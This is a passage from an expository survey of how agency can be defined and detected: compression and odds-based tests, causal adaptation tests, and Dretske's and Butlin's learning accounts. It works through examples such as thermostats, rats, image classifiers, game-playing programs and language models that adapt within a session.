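The inefficient triangle gets much higher odds of being an agent than the efficient one. The odds measure how strong the evidence for agency is, not how good the agent is. The inefficient triangle reached the blue balloon, which was hard to get to, and a long route there, even a poor one, gives the observer many moves that the goal helps to explain.

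In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. The device description scored 64.5 and an agent description that allowed only one goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change occasionally, the agent score for the same movements dropped to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent. The method can therefore detect only the kinds of agent that the observer has thought to include.

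### Reactive agents

This method does not require the system to have memory. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level by mapping the present position to a move, without searching through possible continuations. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter and predicts much of what the network does. So there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system with a frozen policy.

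In the grid, the devices have more memory than the agents. A device's move depends partly on its previous move, whereas an agent with a fixed goal needs only its present position. The agents have a map, while the devices sense only the cell ahead. But giving the devices their position would not have helped them on a direct route, because every cell along the way would be a new situation, where the device mixture can do no better than chance.

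A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Bennett would prefer the mechanical explanation in such a tie, whereas giving the two explanations equal prior probability favours neither.

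Using the method beyond toy worlds requires a way to set the weights. One standard choice halves a device's weight for each extra bit in the computer program that describes it. But such a program can include a general procedure for finding the best way to reach a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device. The device description is longer only by the fixed length of that procedure, which limits the agent description's advantage however long the record is.

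Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising programs for computing time as well. This can have the opposite effect, making everything look like an agent, because the time spent on the agent's planning isn't counted. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The size of that penalty is a choice about how to measure agency, and it could decide close cases such as the thermostat. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

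### A goal for every policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask when it is consistent to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave aside whether it really is one. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, which is how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then invents an environment that the system might "believe" it is in, and marks certain events there as success. The observer can consistently attribute this belief and goal to the system if no other policy would give a better chance of at least one success in that environment.

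This excludes nothing. For any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible, so that the policy is uniquely best. Under this attribution, the motion-activated light turns on because it believes that it would otherwise lose any chance of success. Policies with some randomness are never uniquely best, but they too have permissible attributions, even if only trivial ones. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the proofs.

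The result shows mathematically what Dennett's lectern example illustrates, that one cannot identify agents by asking whether some goal fits their behaviour, because some goal always does. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach. The weights offer an answer, since a goal that has to spell out every move takes a long description and gets very little weight. But identifying agents then depends on the weights, and McGregor and colleagues have no way yet to say which attributions are better than others. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute and remember.

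They also show how the attributed beliefs must change over time. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to place X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it ends up in place Y, where only action B succeeds. The system can't tell X from Y. If it needs only one success, it should choose B, because its second action matters only if the first step failed. An observer who explains that action as an attempt to succeed from now on has to say the system believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. The attributed belief therefore depends on the system's goal as well as on what it has sensed. For some systems with limited memory, no attribution that updates in this way exists.

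Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a constraint on the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions for reward without seeing the true state of the world. An observer assigns to each internal state *m* of a machine a belief ψ(m), a set of probabilities for the hidden states of some POMDP. When an input moves the machine from *m* to a new state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output in state *m* must also be the best action for someone who holds the belief ψ(m).

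In their example, the machine's whole internal state is one number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that a hidden state has the first of two values. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is 0.1188 or higher. After each input, fixed formulas change the number exactly as Bayes' rule would for a decision problem that E. J. Sondik published in 1978.

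This is stricter than comparing predictions because the machine's working parts must correspond to the attributed beliefs, though the beliefs need not be true. The machine's surroundings may be very different from the problem it "solves", so Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the machine and the problem together.

### Short rules and lucky routes

Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to identifying agents by how well a goal compresses their behaviour. One is that some behaviour is too simple to compress. A thermostat's rule, for example, is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it, even if the thermostat does pursue one. Bennett would accept this result, because he thinks we should not use goals to explain behaviour that follows such a short rule. But someone who regards the thermostat as a simple agent could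 fairly object that the method measures how complicated a system is rather than whether it has a goal.

The other objection is that accidental success looks like agency. Suppose a clockwork toy always makes the same series of moves, and someone happens to put a balloon where the series ends. If the toy's path matches that of the triangle that went straight to its balloon, the toy gets the same odds of 940 to 1.

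*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure meant to capture how likely a policy's success is to be an accident. For each achievable level of success at a given goal, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level. The score depends on how well the most accurate of these policies predicts what the system does. If a prize is behind one of four doors, the most random policy that always wins is to open that door every time, and it perfectly predicts a system that does so. A system that picks doors at random wins a quarter of the time. The most random policy with that success rate is also to guess, which gives every door the same probability and so doesn't help predict the system's choices.

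The measure applies to a whole policy rather than to one recorded path, which matters for the clockwork toy. If someone moved the balloon, the toy would still go to the old place, showing that it was not pursuing the balloon. An observer using the method of Orseau and colleagues could include such trials in the record, and the odds would then favour the view that the toy is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues go further by making the response to this kind of change part of their definition of an agent, which is the adaptation account.

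## Agency as adapting when actions have different consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They introduce this definition by contrasting a firm with a rock. A firm that charges the most profitable price would probably change it if the firm found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, because its size doesn't depend on its effect on the water.

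The adaptation account requires more than feedback. A thermostat responds when the room gets colder, but to count as an agent on this account, it would also have to adapt if closing the switch no longer warmed the room. We can test this by changing the consequences and watching what the system does, or predict the result if we know enough about how the system works.

### Variables and mechanisms

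Kenton and colleagues state the definition in terms of causal graphs. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses a direction (D), which affects the square it ends up in (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U):

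D → X → U

The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slides to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

The graph so far could equally describe three dominoes, but adding the mechanisms shows how the mouse differs from them. A variable's mechanism is the rule that sets its value, given the variables that point to it. For example, X might have the value "right-hand square" on one occasion, but its mechanism is that the mouse ends up where it chose three times out of four. A tilde usually marks a mechanism, so X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is where the cheese usually is, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

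Mechanisms in nature are mostly independent of each other. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way however mountainous a country is. A mouse's policy, however, depends on the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where this independence fails.

An experimenter can intervene on either level. If she pushes the mouse to the left after it has chosen, she changes X on one run, and the mouse can do nothing about it. If she leaves sand on the ice for hundreds of runs, she changes X̃, and the mouse has time to learn. The definition concerns lasting changes like the sand, and the experimenter measures the policy once any learning has settled.

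### Working out the mouse's choice

If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by getting there and being lucky, or by slipping to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The same sums for other values of p and q show when the mouse should change its policy.

| Chance of ending up where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Better choice |
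|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign when either probability crosses one half but not when both do. So the mouse should switch direction if the cheese moves to the other side, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If an experimenter makes both changes, or only lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the best choice stays the same and a good agent will behave as before. A failure to adapt therefore counts against a system only if the change made another policy better.

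### The arrows that reveal an agent

Since the policy responds to the cheese and to the ice, there is an arrow from each of their mechanisms to the policy:

Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃

These arrows point the opposite way from those in the original graph. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets cheese, and the way cheese is distributed affects how the mouse chooses. To find out which of the two the mouse is pursuing, Kenton and colleagues cut some of the original arrows and check whether the policy still responds.

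If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The cheese has no outgoing arrows in the graph to cut, so the arrow from Ũ remains after this check.

The experimenter must also check that the mouse adapts its policy in order to produce an effect. To do this, she makes the mouse land in a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was choosing in order to get cheese, it now has no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. An arrow is "terminal" if it survives when she cuts the effects of the possible goal but disappears when she cuts the effects of the choice. A terminal arrow runs from something an agent wants to a decision the agent makes. In the mouse's case, only Ũ → D̃ is terminal.

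A thermostat that learns a household's habits changes its schedule if people start getting up at six instead of seven. But if it only copies the settings people have chosen in the past, it fails the check on effects, because it would change its schedule in the same way with its heater disconnected. Its policy adapts to the household, but not for the sake of any effect. A device that tried out schedules and kept those after which people touched the dial less often would pass.

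Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right graph under strong assumptions. Agents must respond to every change with the best available policy, and only a decision may have a terminal arrow pointing to its mechanism. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedure would find a rat that adapts slowly or badly. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the goal instead. The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), keeps the definition but describes the method more cautiously, as discovering "the presence of agents" given a set of variables and certain assumptions.

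Here too, the problem is that any behaviour fits some goal. Even a rock counts as a perfectly rational agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe does not qualify, because it behaves the same way under every setting.

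### The rewired heater

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room when the thermostat closes its switch. At 18 °C the thermostat closes the switch, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. The controller with an error accumulator does worse, because its running total keeps growing and makes the heater cool the room even more. Neither device changes its policy, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

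A woman who turns the wrong tap in a strange hotel is still an agent, because she doesn't know which tap is which. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) allows for such cases by requiring that a system would adapt "if they were aware" of the change. Ignorance doesn't excuse the thermostat in the same way, because its own readings are evidence of the rewiring. The reading falls whenever the switch is closed, yet the thermostat would keep closing the switch after a thousand such readings, whereas the woman would try the other tap.

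The thermostat would pass with a small addition. It would store the previous temperature and one bit recording the current direction of its rule, and it would reverse the rule if closing the switch had made the room colder. A cold draught could also make it reverse by mistake, but it would respond to what its actions do.

### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, makes a stronger claim in a discussion under zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers. He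 likewise treats a spinal reflex as the result of an agentic decision by evolution.

This does explain why a thermostat seems more like an agent than the rock in the pipe does. Both fail on their own, but nothing that adapts to pipes gave the rock its size. (If a plumber had picked the rock to fit, the rock and the plumber together would pass.)

Still, the two verdicts rest on different kinds of claim. A rat would change its route if its food moved to the other end of the maze, whereas a thermostat would have been designed differently if its designers had known about the heater. If someone rewires the heater tonight, the designers will do nothing about it, and the house will be cold in the morning.

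Including the creation process also makes far too many things count as agents. The makers of a thermometer would have printed a different scale if the liquid shrank as it warmed, and the makers of a hammer would have chosen another shape if nails were soft. If evolution counts as a creation process, hearts and thorns also qualify. The account was meant to separate things that act from things that don't, but it now puts thermostats and hammers in the same group.

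The thermostat itself fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. The second verdict answers a different question, whether a system's effects are accidental or whether something shaped the system to have them. Kenton and colleagues have good reason to care about that question, since they want to know what artificial systems will push towards, and how someone made a system is evidence about this even if the system can no longer adapt.

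Everitt also seems to want a narrower category, and in the same discussion he proposes to study "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than through whatever made them. He thinks a human would qualify, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar distinction between what a designer or evolution builds in and what an individual learns.

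One could instead include every kind of adaptation and record how fast each happens. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring adaptation at different timescales, and they rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. This helps with comparisons, but one still has to say what is adapting, because a species can grow warmer fur over generations without any individual animal adapting.

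### Frozen policies

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and adjusts its policy to get more reward. Kenton and colleagues count this training process as an agent. The resulting policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes after training.

Suppose a tournament reverses the rules of a board game, so that the side that used to win now loses. A game-playing program with a frozen policy will keep making moves that were excellent under the old rules, and lose. Retraining under the new rules would produce a different policy. On the explanatory account, such programs are agents, since "it wants to win" predicts their moves so well. On the adaptation account they are not, and that prediction works only while the game is the one they were trained on.

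| System | Changed consequence | Does the system itself adapt? | Would its origin have produced something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Motion-activated light | Switching on the lamp darkens the porch | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Thermostat, with or without an error accumulator | The heater cools | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Thermostat that copies a household's habits | The heater cools | No, though its schedule can change | Yes, through its designers |
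| Bacterium | Swimming up a sugar gradient now does harm | Disputed | Yes, through evolution |
| Game-playing program with a frozen policy | Winning positions now lose | No | Yes, through training |
| Rat | The food is at the other end of the maze | Yes | Yes, through evolution |

The thermometer and the data logger aren't in the table because they do nothing whose consequences one could usefully change.

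*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned a puzzle from 9 million games and then went through reinforcement learning. The further training made the models more decisive but not stubborn. However, it could teach them a new action only if one of their attempts happened to use that action and win. This kind of training therefore adapts to some changes in consequences but not others, depending on what the policy already tries.

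### Language models that adjust within a session

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use the model. But the model takes the session so far as input each time it produces a new output. If a tool fails, the error message becomes part of the next input. In the notation used earlier, the rule π is fixed and the memory *m* grows.

Whether such a system can adapt its policy depends on what counts as the policy. Ryan Carey raised this question in reply to zac_kenton's post. Carey doubted that it has an objectively right answer, and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt answered that the division between variables and mechanisms arises naturally when the same situation repeats many times.

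If the policy is everything in the weights, a language model fails, like the thermostat, because its policy never changes. But then the mouse's policy never changes either, since any learner can be described as a fixed rule with a larger memory. It seems fairer to ask whether the model and the mouse respond differently to the next situation once their actions start having different results. Miehling and colleagues take a similar view. They credit the thermostat with no adaptation and language models with "contextual" adaptation, which leaves the weights unchanged. They rank this below two other kinds, one that alters parameters and one that rests on reflection.

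There is also some evidence that changes in the text can affect behaviour more than changes in the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two in systems that work through a series of programming tasks. Systems that kept earlier experience in their text spent fewer turns searching and reading the code, while those that only updated their weights stayed closer to their original behaviour.

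In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) come close to changing the consequences of a system's actions. People and language models saw one of four nonsense words at a time, such as "baf" or "teq", and answered left or right. A correct answer earned $5 or $25 and a wrong one earned nothing. Then, without warning, the correct answer for every word switched sides. Someone who relearns each word separately has to make four mistakes, whereas someone who infers that the rule has reversed needs only one.

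In some sessions, both groups did the latter. After a single error, people got the next word right more than 90% of the time, and open-weight models about 80%. These figures overstate how well both groups did, because Zeng and Wang selected only sessions with above-chance accuracy on that trial. Fewer model sessions than human sessions met this standard, though larger models met it more often. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the models recovered entirely by reading what had just happened.

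Other tests give mixed results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested except DeepSeek's beat the human participants in a card-sorting task whose rule changes without notice. However, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found that the models they tested adapted rigidly (*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*).

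In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked reliably at a time. The reliable group changed without warning during a session of up to 90 turns. Ye's score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so a model that hedges by calling several groups scores badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 but usually got the job done, because it kept calling the reliable tools alongside the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a more serious problem. When the reliable group was one that had never worked before, the model didn't call it at all in more than half its turns.

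Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. The instruction does not specify which tools will fail or when, so the model still has to find that out from its own failed calls. The thermostat does nothing comparable, which weakens the objection that the adaptation now belongs to the person who wrote the instruction, as the thermostat's belongs to its designers.

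Some systems built on language models therefore pass the test within a session, though less dependably than people do. They keep what they learn only as long as they have the text that records it. Unless something carries that record over, the next session starts with the old assumptions about which tool works.

### Denying the word to reactive software

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a stricter definition of "agent" for software. To qualify, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. This excludes simple chatbots, purely reactive systems, and stateless ones, which process each input without memory. Bent's aim is practical and doesn't extend to the philosophical concept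 of agency. Researchers who mean different things by "agent" can't easily compare results, and the confusion also affects policy.

"Reactive" also has a looser sense in this debate. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that most current AI agents still follow a reactive pattern, because a request, an event or a schedule has to start them. Such a system may remember a great deal once started. Ferreira allows that it can be an agent if it has at least some perception, intent, sense of what matters, constraint and feedback.

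Applying Bent's criteria to a language model requires deciding where the system ends. The network by itself is stateless because it computes each output only from the text it receives, but the system has state if it includes the software that stores the session and sends it back to the network.

Meeting Bent's criteria is also neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the adaptation test. A stateless language model that receives a single message explaining that left and right have swapped can act on it correctly without remembering anything. A warehouse robot that tracks its position and plans long routes, but has a fixed model of how its wheels respond, seems to meet all of Bent's criteria. If a mechanic swaps the wires to its left and right motors, it will still plan a good route but will drive into the shelves, and nothing in its design will lead it to steer the other way next time.

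## Agency as behaviour shaped by the individual's own learning

The warehouse robot fails the adaptation test because of what it would do if someone swapped its wires. On the learning account, whether it is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Dretske developed this account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and a later essay, *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). He held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and wrote in the essay, "The thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007). A rat can meet Dretske's standard for thinking, but he believed that only an individual's own learning can give thought this explanatory role.

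### Why it happens and why it is wired that way

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use an example to explain the distinction at the centre of Dretske's theory. You are visiting a friend on a warm day and the garage door opens by itself. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. But you would probably still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps your friend wants the dog to get out in hot weather, or did it as a joke.

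The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the door opens now. Your friend's wiring job is the structuring cause, which explains why heat opens the door instead of, say, ringing the doorbell. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

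Dretske applied the distinction to behaviour, which he defined as a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. If someone lifts a rat's paw, the rat has not done anything, because the cause of the movement is outside it. When the rat lifts its own paw, biology can explain what triggered C and how C moved the muscles, but Dretske thought that beliefs and desires explain why C causes M rather than some other movement.

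He needs the idea of indication for this. One state indicates another if the two are reliably correlated, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. The bend of the strip in an ordinary thermostat indicates the temperature, which is why an engineer connected the strip to the heater. So what the strip indicates helps to explain the wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs and goals.

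Evolution connected a plant's internal states to its behaviour. The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside the plant must correlate with the season. Dretske takes the example from botanists who say that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. He rejects the phrase because the plant would change colour even if no pollinators came.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out what Dretske requires for an output to be an action:

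1. Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The thermostat and the plant have the correlation but not the learning.

### How a light comes to make a rat press a lever

Dretske's model case is a rat in a box with a lever and a light. The rat gets food only if it presses the lever while the light is on. Before training, the light already produces some state C in the rat's brain, but C has no particular tendency to make the rat press. Eventually, the rat happens to press while the light is on, and it gets food.

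That one success does not show that the light matters. Suppose a fan was also running, and the rat has an internal state that indicates the fan. Suppose too that the rat learns by a simple rule. After each press, every indicator active at the time has its connection to pressing strengthened by one point if food arrives and weakened by one point if it does not.

| Press | Light | Fan | Food | Strength of light's connection | Strength of fan's connection |
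|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | On | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | On | Off | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Off | On | No | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | On | On | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Off | Off | No | 3 | 0 |

After the first press, the two connections are equally strong. After the sixth, only the light makes the rat press. The successful presses had the light in common, which no single press could have revealed. To explain the habit, we therefore have to mention a similarity between separate events. The rat need not remember any of them, because this rule keeps only two numbers, the strengths of the connections.

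The rat's senses must also treat different flashes as alike. If each flash produced a completely new internal state, each state's connection would start at zero, and the rat would never form the habit.

Once the rat has learned the habit, a flash of light triggers C, and C makes the rat press. The structuring cause is that C indicated the light during this rat's training, when pressing in the light brought food. Dretske says C has thereby acquired the function of indicating the light and now counts as a simple belief that the light is on.

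Like Davidson, Dretske holds that a belief produces behaviour only together with a desire, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains. According to Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), Dretske takes a basic desire for something to be the tendency to form connections like the rat's when a movement brings that thing about.

This sketch of learning fits some of what biologists have found in nerve cells. Lockery and Stich compare it with experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's touch-sensitive cells with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that cell produced a stronger gill response, while a cell whose activity they had not paired with shocks did not. The training only strengthened an existing connection, but this is enough for Dretske's account, because what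 the cell indicated explains why its connection grew stronger and the other cell's did not.

### A classifier that learns and a program that plays

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions for agency are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each category a probability for a given image and then receives the correct label. A procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the correct answer more likely next time. Eventually, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and, because of that correlation, causes the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin compares it to a heart, which performs a function without being an agent.

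AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the system's outputs do not affect later inputs. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and the changes in its score. The score changes don't specify which move would have been best, and DQN's moves affect what appears on the screen next.

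DQN learns by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. (Later rewards count for slightly less.) After each action, it moves the estimate some way towards correcting this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

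Suppose a game offers a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. In the first game, the program happens to take the key and open the door. The key's estimate stays at zero, but the door's rises to 5. When the program takes the key again, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so the program now rates the key above the coin because the key leads to the door, even though taking it earns no points.

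AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its training contains no information about how one output affects the next input. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. By "sensitive to instrumental value" he means that the process is influenced by information about how outputs lead from one input to the next, and that it works to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

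A system that learns and behaves usefully is not necessarily an agent. Suppose a network is trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves. The copy has learned, and its moves are just as useful, but Butlin denies that it is an agent because its training was sensitive only to whether its moves matched DQN's. He also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training did not teach it to exploit this. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could teach it to, so Butlin's reason for exclusion would not apply to models that have since had such training.

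His condition also bears on the simplest conditioning experiments. He says that programs for choosing between slot machines are generally not agents, since their choices affect their winnings but not the situation they face next. The rat has to walk to the lever before it can press it, and it can learn longer sequences of actions, so its task resembles the programs' task only if one considers just the light, the press and the food. The slug's training involved no such sequences, because the shocks came whatever the slug did.

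| System | What explains its response? | Meets Dretske's conditions? | Meets Butlin's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, with or without an error accumulator | Its designer's choices | No | No |
| Thermostat that copies a household's habits | Past settings of the dial | Yes | No |
| Image classifier | Past labels | Yes | No |
| Sea slug trained with shocks | Past pairings of touch and shock | Yes | Not through this training |
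| Game-playing program with a frozen policy | Results of past games | Yes | Yes, if it learned by reinforcement |
| Rat | Results of past presses | Yes | Yes |

Butlin considers whether agency should require a continuing ability to learn, but prefers to base it on how a system's outputs came about. He therefore still counts a game-playing program that no longer learns as an agent, whereas the adaptation account does not. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske, by contrast, called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that intelligence must be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be. This is surprising, because Dretske's 1988 book mentions artificial networks that learn.

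### Why not evolution?

Dennett asked why the link between a state and a behaviour has to come from learning when evolution or design could also establish it. Butlin mentions the reply that plants and thermostats would then count as agents, but finds it unsatisfying. This reply would not persuade anyone who already thinks a thermostat is a simple agent.

Learning closely parallels natural selection. Traits spread through a population because of their effects on reproduction, and habits persist in an animal because of the feedback they produce. Butlin uses this parallel to argue that both processes can give something a function. Unlike selection, which changes populations, learning changes the individual.

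Dretske's remark about the gilia makes most sense as a claim about the individual's past. A particular plant would change colour even if no pollinator had ever visited it, whereas the trained rat wouldn't press if its own presses had never brought food. Anyone who agrees with Butlin that frozen game-playing programs are agents needs this reading rather than one about the future, on which the plant would keep changing colour even if it stopped attracting pollinators. A frozen program would also keep playing the same way if it started to lose.

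This shows that the rat's own successes explain its behaviour in a way that the plant's do not. It doesn't show that agency depends on this, and some unlearned behaviour makes the requirement look too strict. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* describes female sticklebacks that respond correctly to a male's red belly without having had any chance to learn what it means. Such a fixed response may not be an action, but other unlearned behaviour is more flexible. Suppose programmers give a program a complete map of a building, and it can work out the best route to any room. If someone closes a corridor and updates the map, the program finds another route. Butlin denies that such planners are agents because they have not learned anything. Yet he counts a frozen network as an agent if it has learned a single route by trial and error, even though it will follow that route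 into the closed corridor, and it is hard to see why the network has the better claim to agency.

The best reason to think that agency requires learning may be that agency requires control, and behaviour built in by someone else is under that person's control. Räz defends this view in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (2016), using a small program that plays an invasion game. An attacker shows a left or right arrow before moving, and the program has to block the attacker. At first, the program's responses don't depend on which arrow it is shown. Rewards for successful blocks then change the probabilities that govern its responses, and Räz argues that control gradually passes from the designers to the program.

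He thinks that not every effect of the past on present behaviour is enough for control, so the controller with an error accumulator would not qualify just by keeping a running total. He also accepts that newborn babies are not agents. But learning doesn't remove the designers' influence, since they also chose the learning rule and the rewards.

### A duplicate with no past

In the version of Davidson's thought experiment that *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes, lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson forms by chance. This "Swampman" would walk and talk exactly as Davidson would, but he has never learned anything. A chance duplicate of the trained rat would likewise press the lever as soon as the light came on, but on Dretske's account its first press would not be an action, because nothing in its own past explains why the light makes it press.

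Many people find it hard to accept that agency depends on the individual's own learning. Ludwig asks us to imagine becoming convinced that someone, perhaps oneself, has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons. If you found out you were five minutes old, you would presumably still think you had opened the window because you wanted fresh air.

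Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Richmond, in *What really lives in the swamp*, describes a common defence of this kind of answer, which draws on Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds*. The defence is that science needs categories whose members are alike for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them applies to the others. Swampman is like a human being only by accident, so he may not belong in the same category, however similar he looks.

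This defence works better for explanation than for prediction. Anyone who treated the duplicate rat as an agent would predict its first press correctly, so the duplicate counts as an agent on the explanatory account. But they would be wrong about why it responds to the light. The disagreement may also be short-lived. If pressing keeps bringing food, and the habit would fade without it, the duplicate's own experience soon becomes part of the reason it presses.

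Copied software is a more practical problem. A company might train one game-playing program and install copies on a thousand computers. The copies have never played a game, but their similarity to the original is no accident. If they count as agents because training shaped the policy they received, then a system can be an agent because of learning it did not do itself. That makes it harder to exclude the stickleback, whose response exists because of what happened to its ancestors. A defender of Dretske could reply that a copied program is the same learner continuing in another place, whereas a young fish is a new individual, but Dretske's conditions do not settle what counts as the same learner.

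### Does the rat need a belief?

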